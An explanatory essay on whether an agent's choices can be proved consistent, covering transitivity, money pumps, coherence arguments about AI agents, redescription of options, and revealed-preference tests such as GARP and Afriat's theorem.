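# Can an agent's behaviour be proved consistent or inconsistent?

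## What would it mean to prove that an agent's choices are consistent or inconsistent?

In economics, psychology and philosophy, an agent's choices are consistent when one stable set of preferences could account for all of them. The agent may be a shopper, a volunteer in a laboratory, an animal or a computer program. Economists rely on consistency whenever they infer what people want from what they buy, and many philosophers treat it as part of rational choice. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement would push any machine towards consistency, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. All these uses raise the question of what an observer would have to see to show that an agent's choices fit a single set of preferences, or that they do not.

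### Options, preferences and utility

Suppose a pizza counter sells slices with onion, pineapple or mushroom (the toppings come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017)). Each slice is an option, which is something the agent can choose, under a stated description. The menu is the set of slices available at a given moment. On Monday the menu is onion and pineapple, and a customer takes onion. On Tuesday it is pineapple and mushroom, and she takes pineapple. Each purchase shows a revealed preference, which is a ranking inferred from what she took when something else was available.

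Economists write x ≻ y for "the agent prefers x to y", x ∼ y for "the agent is indifferent between them", and x ≽ y for "one or the other of these". With that notation, the textbook conditions on preferences are short. The chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, on the foundations of economics, starts from these two:

- Completeness: for every x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. The agent can compare any two options, even if the comparison comes out as a tie.
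- Transitivity: for every x, y and z, if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. An agent who prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom also prefers onion to mushroom.

If both hold over a finite list of options, one can rank the options and number them so that better options get higher numbers and tied options get the same number. The numbers are a utility function u, with u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For the customer, onion, pineapple and mushroom could be numbered 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 0, since only the order matters. Utility here means position in a ranking, not pleasure. To rationalise a set of choices is to find a ranking, or a utility function, under which every observed choice was a best one. The customer's choices on Monday and Tuesday are easy to rationalise. But if on Wednesday she takes mushroom when she could have had onion, and each of her choices reflects a strict preference,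 no utility function can rationalise all three choices, because it would have to satisfy u(onion) > u(pineapple) > u(mushroom) > u(onion).

Choices with uncertain outcomes need a further condition, called independence. It requires that, for all lotteries L, M and N and any probability p above zero, L ≻ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≻ pM + (1−p)N. If an agent prefers one gamble to another, it should still prefer that gamble when each has the same chance of being replaced by the same third gamble.

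Yudkowsky illustrates inconsistency with a version of the Allais paradox. He reports that most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, while most people in a separate group prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is equivalent to a 50% chance of facing the first. If the utility of winning nothing is set at 0, anyone with both preferences would need u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m) and 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling the second inequality gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. If each majority holds in the population at large, some people must have both preferences, but the answers don't identify any of them because different people answered the two questions.

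Violations of completeness are hard to detect in a record of choices. A customer who cannot compare onion with pineapple still chooses one or neither, and an observer who treats every choice as a preference will record a preference either way. Transitivity is easier to test, and most of the argument about consistency depends on it.

### The taxi rider

A taxi rider starts in Berkeley with $150. She pays $50 to go to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to go back to Berkeley. In an early version of this story, Omohundro used Palo Alto instead of San Jose, and the trips used up time and energy instead of money. The $50 fares come from Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

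At each stop the rider could have stayed put, so each fare seems to reveal a strict preference for the next city. Put together, the three rides give Berkeley ≻ San Jose ≻ San Francisco ≻ Berkeley, which is a circle, and no utility function can represent a circle. She is back where she started and $150 poorer. (A trader who arranged such trades on purpose would be running a money pump.)

The example depends on an assumption that isn't among the rider's recorded choices. Counting her cash, she chose San Francisco with $100 over Berkeley with $150, then San Jose with $50 over San Francisco with $100, then Berkeley with $0 over San Jose with $50. These choices fit a consistent ranking of the four bundles, with Berkeley with $0 at the top. The contradiction appears only if the observer adds that she would rather be in Berkeley with $150 than in Berkeley with nothing. Hardly anyone would dispute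 that, and Yudkowsky states the same assumption in a footnote to his pizza example, but it is a premise about what she wants, and nobody observed her make that choice.

### Statements, dispositions and records

"Consistent" can describe what the rider says, what she would do, or what she has done.

An agent's statements are the easiest to check. Yudkowsky's pizza example begins with a person who says, at the same time, that they prefer onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. A listener can spot the inconsistency before the person orders anything. But people misreport their preferences, and someone who states circular preferences may still order the same pizza every day.

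An agent's dispositions are what she would choose from every possible menu, including menus she will never be offered. Most of the theory concerns these dispositions or the state of mind behind them, and neither can be observed. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of how King Charles would choose if it were up to him whether the United States stays in NATO, which is no easier to observe than what he prefers. Ngo adds that the standard axioms govern an agent's preferences at a single moment, over mutually exclusive outcomes. Once one outcome has happened, the agent's ranking of the rest may change without violating the axioms. But an observer can only collect choices one after another, so those choices are evidence of the agent's dispositions at any one moment only if the dispositions stayed the same throughout.

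The record, meaning the finite list of choices that somebody wrote down, can be proved consistent or inconsistent in the strict sense. Once everyone agrees on how to describe the options and which choices to treat as showing a strict preference, they can calculate whether some ranking rationalises the list. Economists do this for shopping data by checking a condition called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). The disagreement is mostly about what the record proves about the agent.

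### One claim about every menu, one about a few

An agent's dispositions are consistent if there is a ranking such that, for every menu, what she would choose from that menu is a best option on it. The number of menus to check grows quickly with the number of options. With three toppings, only four menus offer a real choice, the three pairs and the full set. With n options there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 such menus, which is 1,013 for ten options and 1,048,555 for twenty. At one choice a minute, day and night, testing all the menus for twenty options would take about two years. Testing only the 190 pairs would not be enough, because a ranking over pairs fixes what she would choose from larger menus only if she follows a ranking, and whether she does is what is being tested.

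A record with no inconsistencies is therefore weak evidence about choices from menus outside it. The customer's choices on Monday and Tuesday fit the order onion, pineapple, mushroom, but they fit equally well with a disposition to choose mushroom over onion. That disposition would make the customer's choices cyclic the first time both slices were on offer together.

An agent is inconsistent, by contrast, if there is some set of menus from which its choices fit no ranking. One such set is enough to prove inconsistency, and three taxi rides could provide it. In principle, then, inconsistency should be much easier to prove than consistency, since an observer can stop at the first violation (a set of recorded choices that breaks the axiom under test).

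What spoils this is that no record contradicts consistency by itself. It contradicts consistency together with several other assumptions, and logic alone only tells the observer that something in the bundle is false. For a circle of choices the bundle looks like this:

- The options were the same each time.
- The agent's preferences were the same each time.
- Each choice reflected a strict preference.
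- The agent made no error.

The options may not be the same each time. In Ngo's view, the rider never returns to quite the same state, because by the time she gets back to Berkeley she is older and has new memories. An observer who may redescribe the options freely can make any circular choices look consistent. The essay *consistencies as meta preferences* gives a more ordinary example, a traveller who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. The loop makes sense for that person, even though it takes money and time, because "San Francisco on a workday" and "San Francisco on a Saturday" are different things to want.

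Preferences can also shift while the options stand still. The same essay mentions hunger: before lunch a person wants to eat, after lunch not so much, and nobody finds that inconsistent. No coherence theorem, Ngo notes, obliges an agent to keep one utility function over time. (He does think that highly capable machines would have good reason to preserve theirs.)

Indifference can also look like inconsistency. A customer who likes all three toppings equally may take onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion, simply because she grabs the nearest slice. Her choices look like a circle, yet they all fit a utility function that gives every slice the same number. Fares and fees matter so much in these examples because a person who pays a penny to swap slices is presumably not indifferent, though Yudkowsky concedes that a real preference might be too weak to be worth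 the penny. Without a fee, an observer who sees only a handful of choices from the same pair can't tell whether they reflect preference, indifference, a violation or a change of taste.

The agent may choose in error, by misreading the menu, pressing the wrong button or believing something false about what is on offer. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison beside a Juliet he wrongly thinks dead. He chose death when he could have eloped with her, but it would be absurd to conclude that he preferred death to eloping. The chapter also concedes that it would be surprising if a long and complicated enough series of pairwise choices did not reveal intransitivities in everybody, and it compares these to slips in arithmetic. Such slips make a person's record of choices inconsistent, but her preferences may still be consistent.

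People make these assumptions in daily life without thinking about them. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would count that as evidence of incoherent preferences, even though the second offer technically differs because the person now remembers having refused. That seems right, since a change of taste within one second is unlikely. But it isn't impossible, so the two choices don't prove that the person's preferences are incoherent.

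### The two-sided thesis

One reader commented under Yudkowsky's essay that proving an agent consistent or inconsistent takes unrealistically precise and predictable behaviour. The reader objected to the food example because most people don't mechanically choose onion whenever it is available. They like variety, try new things, and sometimes order to impress whoever they are with.

The strength of the thesis depends on what "precise and predictable" means. On one reading, an observer can test for consistency only if the theory predicts exactly what the agent will take. That seems to ask too much. There are eight ways to choose from the three pairs of toppings. Six follow some ranking and two are circular, so an observer who doesn't know which topping the customer likes best could still recognise the two circular patterns. But the theory must at least specify when a choice counts as showing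 a strict preference. If it allows ties and lets a tied agent take either option, it permits all eight patterns.

The demand may instead be on the agent, who must choose the same thing whenever she faces the same menu. This reading is closer to the reader's examples. Suppose the customer chooses onion over pineapple seven times in ten. Then she has no single choice from that menu, and one circle among her purchases may be an accident of which days the observer watched. A theory could describe her exactly, including the 70%, and her next order would still be uncertain. So a theory can be exact even if the agent is unpredictable, and one can accept the thesis on one reading and reject it on the other.

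Predictable behaviour would not be enough to show whether an agent's choices are consistent. Omohundro's talk describes a male bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours, and returned to do so every day for a month. He offers the bird as an example of a flaw in a preference system. But by his account, the bird mistook its reflection for a rival, and a bird with consistent preferences and that one false belief would have attacked the bumper just as often.

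## Can any choice count as inconsistent if the options can be described differently?

An observer who calls a circle of choices inconsistent assumes that each option was the same every time it came up. That assumption is hard to check, because no two occasions are alike in every respect and a record of choices doesn't show which differences mattered to the agent.

Suppose a shopper swaps some oranges for a package of grapes and, a few minutes later, swaps grapes for oranges. A bystander who describes the goods as "oranges" and "grapes" will conclude that her preference flipped. But suppose she only cares whether the fruit will last the week, and each time she traded fruit that was about to spoil for fruit that would keep. If the goods are described by freshness, both trades show the same preference.

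### How a new description removes a cycle

The pizza customer's choices formed a circle, with onion over pineapple on Monday, pineapple over mushroom on Tuesday, and mushroom over onion on Wednesday. If Tuesday's and Wednesday's mushroom slices count as different options, the choices fit a ranking with Wednesday's mushroom at the top, followed by onion, pineapple and Tuesday's mushroom, which an observer could number 4, 3, 2 and 1. The contradiction disappears because it required the same mushroom slice at both ends of the chain.

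An observer can go further and label every option with the occasion on which it came up. No option then appears in two choices, so the observer can assign 1 to whatever the customer took and 0 to whatever she left. This works for any record of choices, however long, even if the person chose by flipping a coin. But the resulting utility function assigns no numbers to the slices on offer on Thursday.

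### Momentary states and whole histories

Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* is about this freedom to redescribe. Ngo disputes Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents will look coherent to humans. Yudkowsky's reasoning is that strong optimisation would have removed any wasteful inconsistency that a human could predict. To apply axioms about a single moment to behaviour over time, we first have to define the outcomes, and Ngo tries two definitions.

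Under the state definition, an outcome is the state of the whole universe at one instant. An agent's behaviour is coherent if each state can be given a fixed value such that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total value. This total is the value of the next state plus the value the agent can expect from later states if it keeps choosing the best actions.

If only the city matters, the taxi rider's circling is incoherent under this definition. Suppose a day in San Francisco is worth 6 to her, a day in San Jose 5 and a day in Berkeley 4, and each day's fare costs her 1. Circling for ever gives her an average of 5 a day, or 4 after the fare, while staying in San Francisco gives her 6. This holds for any values, because the average of the three is never higher than the best of them, so a rider who pays to circle for ever always does worse than she would by staying in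 the best city.

On the history definition, an outcome is the entire course of the universe. The rider may then prefer histories in which she goes round in a circle. Ngo credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with pointing out that any behaviour fits some ranking of histories. Shah's method gives the agent 1 point at each step for doing what it would in fact do, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for doing anything else. If the rider can ride or stay at each of three stops, there are eight possible histories. Her actual history scores 3, and each of the others scores at most 2. If she had stayed at the second stop, the same method would have ranked that history highest.

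Shah used this to argue that a machine doesn't necessarily pursue goals just because its behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches at random also maximises one. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that his argument is technically sound but says he missed an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

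So the history definition is useless for finding inconsistency. The state definition, at least at first sight, is too strict, because it excludes preferences that seem reasonable. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the universe can settle whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to him a musician who wants to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Ngo thinks most people care about histories in this way to some extent, for instance when they act on moral rules.

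If the state definition is taken literally, no agent counts as inconsistent either. A snapshot of the universe includes the rider's age and memories, so she never returns to an earlier state, and no agent ever faces the same choice twice.

The natural fix is to group snapshots by the features that people consider important, so that Berkeley before the trip and Berkeley after it count as one outcome. Ngo says that the standard arguments for coherence then no longer apply. This is a little too strong, because the mathematics holds for any fixed list of outcomes. If the rider's preferences among three cities go in a circle, no utility function over those three cities will fit them. But nothing in the mathematics requires the rider to treat every return to Berkeley as the same outcome. Ngo prefers to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk instead about "goal-directedness",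 which is openly subjective. He later added a note to the essay saying that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, although he still agreed with its general argument. His doubts don't affect the point about cycles, since an observer can remove a cycle by splitting an option without using either definition.

Another response is to accept Shah's point and consider which utility functions agents are likely to have. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, describes a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If something makes the creature more consistent, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to come to want one exact sequence of red and blue purchases. That is plausible, and it gives an observer some reason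 to think that a circling rider is confused and does not love circles for their own sake. But it is a view about which desires are common, which nobody could infer from the rider's three trips.

### Choices that depend on the menu

Economists had run into the same difficulty decades earlier. Amartya Sen studied cases where a person's choice between two things depends on what else is on the menu. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, give a version of his best-known kind of example. A party guest always takes an apple when the tray holds several apples, several oranges and several pears. When it holds one apple and several oranges, he always takes an orange. If the options are "apple", "orange" and "pear", no strict ranking fits his choices, because he picks apple over orange from the first tray and orange over apple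 from the second. But the guest may think it rude to take the last apple. If so, "one of several apples" and "the only apple" are different options, and he ranks an orange below the first and above the second.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012), he set out to argue that it is. One could also draw a much weaker conclusion from the fruit example, that a record of people's choices should include their manners as well as the fruit.

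The strong conclusion looks right for the guest. Taking an apple from one tray and an orange from another is inconsistent only given an assumption about what he was trying to do, unlike asserting a sentence and then denying it. His choices clash if he wanted the tastiest fruit, but not if he wanted the tastiest fruit he could politely take.

A menu can affect a choice through the information it gives, as well as through manners. A customer who would usually choose an onion slice over a pineapple one might choose pineapple when the counter also offers yesterday's onion at half price, because she now wonders how old the other onion slice is. Her tastes haven't changed.

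The observer may also misidentify the options the agent is choosing between. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the example of a man who receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and chooses A. He ignores the contents and prefers whichever file is on top, but an observer would infer that he prefers candidate A. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that economists can't avoid assumptions about what goes on in people's minds, including how people perceive the objects in front of them.

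### "Everyone maximises something"

In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland gave an argument that seems to settle the matter by logic alone. He stated the basic premise of mainstream economics as "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". He argued that nobody can verify this because it covers an unlimited number of decision makers. Nobody can refute it either, because an observer who shows that a person does not maximise one thing still has infinitely many other candidates to rule out.

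Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, traces this reasoning to the philosopher John Watkins and rejects it. The reasoning does work for a claim such as "for every metal there exists some acid that will dissolve it", because a metal that a thousand acids have failed to dissolve may still dissolve in the next one. A utility function is different because it has to fit all of a person's choices at once. Mongin illustrates this with the claim that some number k satisfies y = kx in every observation. Suppose the first observation is x = 1 and y = 3, which requires k to be 3, and the second is x = 2 and y = 8, which requires k to be 4. These two observations rule out all of the infinitely many possible values of k, without any need to test them one by one.

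Similarly, if an agent chooses bundle of goods A over B, B over C, and C over A, and at least one of those choices is strict, then no utility function over the three bundles can fit its choices.

Mongin also mentions a version of the claim in which k may differ between observations. It can then be 3 in the first and 4 in the second, which makes the claim trivial. An observer who gives each choice its own set of options makes the same change. Mongin's refutation avoids this problem only because he stipulates that the three bundles are given and observable. Boland later replied that he was asking whether anyone can stop a defender of the theory from answering each failure with another function, and that it had never mattered to him whether the axioms are refutable. If the bundles stay fixed, the defender can be stopped, because no other function over them exists. The defender can avoid this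 by changing the bundles.

Bruce Caldwell had agreed with Boland's conclusion for a different reason. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, his 1983 reply argued that the premise is untestable because it leaves open what people maximise. He thought one might as well say that they maximise "glitch" without knowing what glitch is. Dasgupta and colleagues answer that the test doesn't require knowing what glitch is, because a circle of strict choices among fixed options rules out maximising glitch just as it rules out maximising pleasure. Caldwell also argued that economists can blame any violation on a change in the person's tastes or information. Dasgupta and colleagues avoid this by counting someone as a decision-maker only if she always chooses the same option from the same set, so a change of taste is itself a failure of the hypothesis.

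They reject these arguments but reach Boland's conclusion in a different way. They describe a diner who eats beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones. An observer who doesn't know about the weather sees him choose differently from the same two dishes and can't find any ranking that fits. If the observer instead treats each dish in each kind of weather as a separate option, making four, a ranking is easy to find. The weather is only one of infinitely many features that might matter to the diner. So when an observer finds an apparent violation, either the diner has violated the axiom or the observer has listed the options wrongly, or both, and the diner's choices don't show which.

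Choices that look consistent can also be inconsistent when the options are described differently. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea on three mornings. On the first morning the coffee is in a blue cup and the tea in a green one. On the second the coffee is in green and the tea in red, and on the third the coffee is in red and the tea in blue. An observer who records only the drinks sees a steady preference for coffee. But if she cares only about the cups, her choices are inconsistent, because she has chosen blue over green, green over red, and red over blue.

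Dasgupta and colleagues accept that an observer could refute consistency if she controlled every conceivable feature of the situation and knew that she did, though they doubt that such an experiment makes sense. They also concede that other fields face the same problem, since any experiment tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the conditions. This concession weakens their result in practice. Chemists can work despite the problem because they can test many of their background assumptions separately, and an observer of choices can sometimes do the same. She can reverse the pile of files, or offer the diner both dishes on a warm evening and again on a cold one. She can't test infinitely many features, so she will never have a proof, but she can find out whether a particular feature, such as the weather, affects the choice.

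### Fixing the descriptions in advance

The usual reply is to fix the list of options before anyone chooses. If the observer has already listed "mushroom slice" as one option, she can't split it in two after seeing the result to make the choices look consistent. But someone still has to decide which list to use, and they can't base that decision on the agent's recorded choices because there aren't any yet.

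In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, a man called Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering in the Alps because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the Alps over home because staying home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular if there are only three options, but not if staying home after turning down the Alps is a different option from staying home after turning down Rome.

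On Broome's principle, whether Maurice is consistent depends on whether it is rational for him to care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home. Two people can agree on everything he has done and still disagree about this. One who thinks that cowardice is a good reason to avoid an outcome will count four options and find him consistent, while one who thinks the worry is silly will count three and find him inconsistent. Maurice could not settle the disagreement with another choice, because nobody can offer him the two ways of staying at home as alternatives. They differ in what he turned down, and if he were choosing between them he would be turning down something else.

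Broome used this against a view associated with David Hume, that a person's preferences can be unreasonable when they conflict with each other, but no preference is unreasonable in itself. If any difference between options can justify a preference, anyone can remove any conflict by describing the options differently. To require consistency, one therefore has to accept that some preferences are unreasonable in themselves.

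An observer could try to avoid this by keeping only the distinctions that help her forecast later choices. This works well for the diner. Suppose he has eaten twenty dinners. A ranking fits all twenty whether the observer labels the dishes by weather or by date, but only the weather labels let her forecast the next dinner, once someone has checked a thermometer. Similarly, if the man with the files keeps taking the top one however the observer arranges them, "top file" is a better description than "candidate A".

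A customer might choose onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion every time, for years. Her preferences are a textbook case of intransitivity, but they are also perfectly predictable. An observer can forecast her choices from a ranking that treats "mushroom against onion" and "mushroom against pineapple" as different options. Requiring descriptions to help predict choices rules out labels such as dates, which never recur, but not menus, which do. To find her inconsistent, the observer has to ban descriptions that mention the rest of the menu. The same ban would also make the guest who leaves the last apple inconsistent. Treating the two cases differently requires a reason why rudeness makes a real difference to an apple but the presence of an onion slice makes none to mushroom, and neither record of choices contains such a reason.

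Rubinstein and Salant describe a way of choosing hotels that raises the same problem. A traveller first crosses out any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another on the list, then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose that hotel B beats hotel C on both stars and price, and that she would take A over B, and C over A if those were the only two. From all three she takes A, because B eliminates C. No ranking of the three hotels fits these choices, yet her two-step rule predicts all of them, and it implies that she will never take C from a list that includes B. The observer could also split C into "C with B on the list" and "C without B on the list", and put the first at the bottom of a single ranking and the second at the top. Both accounts predict the same choices among these hotels, but only the ranking describes her as maximising something.

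A third proposal, suggested by a reader of Ngo's essay, is to treat two histories as the same outcome if no process that selects or designs agents would ever favour one over the other. An observer then can't claim that the twitching robot wanted exactly the pattern of twitches it produced, because nothing that led to the robot's existence favoured that pattern. This seems more objective than judging what is reasonable, but the observer has to know a lot about where the agent came from. The robot's behaviour would also still fit a utility function that is indifferent between all patterns of twitching.

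In ordinary cases these judgements are not very controversial. Experimenters often pay people in money because almost everyone values one pound the same as another. A coin collector may not, and an experimenter who suspects that a participant collects coins can ask her. Her answer may be useful evidence, but the verdict then depends on what she says as well as on her choices.

### Changes of taste and a liking for variety

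Suppose the customer takes onion on Monday and pineapple on Tuesday, from the same two slices. An observer can record this as a change of taste, with a different ranking for each day, or as one unchanging ranking of four options, with Monday's onion above Monday's pineapple and Tuesday's pineapple above Tuesday's onion. She never gets to choose between a slice on Monday and a slice on Tuesday, so her choices fit both accounts equally well. Whether a change of taste counts as an inconsistency depends on whether the date is part of the option, so Caldwell could disagree with Dasgupta and colleagues about it without disagreeing about any fact.

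Something may still be wrong with an agent whose tastes change. Another reader objected to Ngo that an agent who can foresee the change would do better to act on a compromise between what it wants now and what it will want later. Someone who saves all year for a piano, knowing that she will want to sell it at a loss the week it arrives, does seem to be making a mistake. But the objection applies only to changes that an agent can foresee. It also doesn't apply to a hungry person who stops wanting food after lunch, because her wants before and after the meal don't conflict.

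The customer may instead like variety, in which case each option includes what she ate before. "Pineapple after onion" is then a different option from "pineapple after pineapple". The taxi rider may like variety too. Suppose any city is worth 9 to her on the day she arrives and 3 on each further day, with fares at 1 as before. Circling now gives her 8 a day, while staying put gives her 3 a day after the first. An observer who assigns each city one fixed value will conclude that she is wasting money by circling, but she is doing the best she can if the description of each option includes the city she was in the day before.

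A taste for variety and a lasting change of taste lead to different forecasts, whereas treating Monday's and Tuesday's slices as different options leads to none. If the customer's tastes changed for good on Tuesday, she should take pineapple again on Wednesday. If she likes variety, she should go back to onion. Rather than wait, an experimenter can run a better test by deciding what the customer eats beforehand and comparing only choices that follow the same meal. If her choices still form a circle, a taste for variety that depends only on the previous meal doesn't explain it.

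Each added feature multiplies the number of situations to observe. Three toppings make three pairs. If the last meal matters, there are nine combinations of a pair and a previous topping, and if the last three meals matter, there are 81. At one dinner a day, it would take nearly three months to see each combination once, and by then the customer's tastes may really have changed.

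## How is a set of choices tested for consistency?

An observer who has fixed the list of options and treats the agent's tastes as constant can test a record of choices by calculation. Economists worked out how to do this for shopping, where prices help a great deal. Prices and a sum of money define a budget, the menu of every bundle of goods the shopper could afford. When she buys one bundle, she passes over all the others in the budget.

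### The weak axiom

Suppose a shopper buys only rice and beans. In the first week, rice costs 2 a kilo and beans cost 1, written as prices (2,1). She buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans, written as the bundle (4,2). In the second week, the prices are (1,2) and she buys (2,4). She spends 10 each week, when the other week's bundle would have cost 8. So each week she turned down the bundle she bought in the other week, even though it was cheaper.

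Her purchases break the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, an agent that chooses x when it could have had a different bundle y must not choose y on another occasion when it could have had x. Paul Samuelson proposed the axiom in 1938 because he wanted to base the theory of demand on observable purchases rather than private feelings. *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, quotes his reasoning that someone who selects batch one over batch two "does not at the same time select two over one". The shopper's purchases were a week apart, so they contradict each other only if her tastes stayed the same.

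### Why longer chains need a stronger axiom

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a cycle of preferences among three. Suppose the shopper also buys lentils, and her record covers three weeks. The table gives the cost of each week's bundle at each week's prices, with the amounts she paid in bold.

| | Week 1's bundle (2,1,2) | Week 2's bundle (2,2,1) | Week 3's bundle (1,2,2) |
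|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, prices (1,2,3) | **10** | 9 | 11 |
| Week 2, prices (3,1,2) | 11 | **10** | 9 |
| Week 3, prices (2,3,1) | 9 | 11 | **10** |

Each week, she could have afforded only one of the other two weeks' bundles. In week 1 it was week 2's bundle, in week 2 it was week 3's, and in week 3 it was week 1's. No two of these purchases contradict each other, so the weak axiom holds. But the three together form a cycle, so no utility function that rises with the amount of food can fit them all.

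Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that the weak axiom does not require preferences to be transitive. Hendrik Houthakker added this requirement in 1950 with the strong axiom, which forbids preference cycles of any length.

Observers need the stronger condition because their records have gaps. Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, restates a classic result for a finite list of options. If the observer knows what the agent would choose from every menu, the weak axiom alone guarantees a complete and transitive ranking. Suppose the pizza customer, offered two slices at a time, takes onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion. When all three are available, she has to take one. If she takes onion, she passes over mushroom, which contradicts her earlier choice of mushroom over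 onion. Taking pineapple or mushroom leads to the same kind of clash, so the three-slice menu turns the circle into a direct reversal. A shopping record never includes every budget, and the one that would expose the reversal may be missing.

### The generalised axiom

The strong axiom is too strict about ties. Suppose rice and beans both cost 1 per unit, and a shopper who finds them interchangeable buys 6 units of rice and 4 of beans one week, then 4 of rice and 6 of beans the next. Both bundles cost 10 in both weeks, so she could have afforded either one each time. Her purchases violate the weak and strong axioms, although she was only indifferent between the bundles. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test purchases without assuming a particular formula for utility. Crawford and De Rock credit him with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference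 (GARP), which allows such ties.

GARP uses two relations between bundles:

- x R y means that the agent bought x when y would have cost the same or less.
- x P y means that the agent bought x when y would have cost strictly less.

A record satisfies GARP if it contains no circle of R steps in which at least one step is also a P step. The choices of rice and beans at equal prices pass because neither step in their circle is a P step. The purchases of (4,2) and (2,4) fail because both steps are P steps.

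The strict relation depends on the assumption that the shopper always values having more. If y was cheaper than x, she could have bought y and a little more of something, which she would have liked better than y alone. She bought x instead, so she must prefer x to y. Without some assumption about what the agent wants, no record of choices could fail the test. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits any purchases. The taxi rider's circle needed a similar assumption about her money.

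The assumption can fail when goods come only in whole units. Suppose a shopper has 3 coins and likes apples and oranges equally. On the first day an apple costs 3 coins and an orange 2, and she buys the apple. On the second day the prices are swapped, and she buys the orange. Each time the other fruit was a coin cheaper, so her choices violate GARP. But the coin she would have saved can't buy any fruit, and if she has no other use for it, a utility function that counts pieces of fruit fits both purchases. Dziewulski and colleagues report a general version of this result. They also report that a utility maximiser will satisfy GARP if at least one good she values can be bought in any quantity, even if that good isn't in the record. So an observer can't tell whether the shopper is inconsistent without knowing what else she could buy with a coin.

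### The calculation

To test a record for GARP, an observer can follow a method that Crawford and De Rock trace to Varian:

1. Work out what every bundle in the record would have cost at every set of prices in the record.
2. Compare each cost with what the agent spent at those prices, and mark which bundles were affordable (R) and which were strictly cheaper (P).
3. Extend R along chains. If a R b and b R c, mark a as revealed preferred to c as well, and continue until no new pairs appear.
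4. Look for a pair in which a is revealed preferred to b, directly or through a chain, while b P a.

The table above completes the first step for the three weeks of rice, beans and lentils. The second step gives week 1 R week 2, week 2 R week 3, and week 3 R week 1. Since week 1 R week 2 and week 2 R week 3, the observer marks week 1's bundle as revealed preferred to week 3's. But in week 3 the shopper paid 10 when week 1's bundle would have cost 9, so week 3 P week 1, and the record contains a violation.

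The test takes little computing. A record of 50 purchases gives a table of 2,500 costs, and Warshall's algorithm, a standard method for completing the chains, needs about 125,000 elementary steps. The calculation doesn't show which purchase was the mistake, because removing any one of the three weeks would break the circle, each leaving a different bundle at the top of the ranking.

### Afriat's theorem

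A circle with a strict step rules out a utility function for purchases, just as it did for pizza slices. It is much less obvious that a utility function must exist when there are no such circles. This is the main content of Afriat's theorem, from *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964).

Number the purchases from 1 to T. Write pₜ for the prices at purchase t and xₜ for the bundle the agent bought. The product pₜ·xₜ is what the agent spent, meaning each price times each quantity, added up. In the version that Dziewulski and colleagues prove, the following four statements are equivalent:

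- The purchases fit a ranking in which every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and strictly positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
- The purchases fit a utility function that is continuous and concave, and that rises whenever the agent gets more of any good.

In the inequality, uₜ is the utility of bundle t, the bundle bought in purchase t. The expression pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at the prices of purchase t, and it is negative if bundle s would have been cheaper. The number λₜ converts money into utility and can be read as the value of one more unit of money at purchase t. If bundle s was more expensive at those prices, it can be better than bundle t by at most the value of the extra money. If it was cheaper, it must be worse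 by at least the value of the saving.

When the shopper bought (4,2) and then (2,4), the other bundle would have been 2 cheaper each time. The inequalities are therefore u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive, so no values of u and λ satisfy both inequalities.

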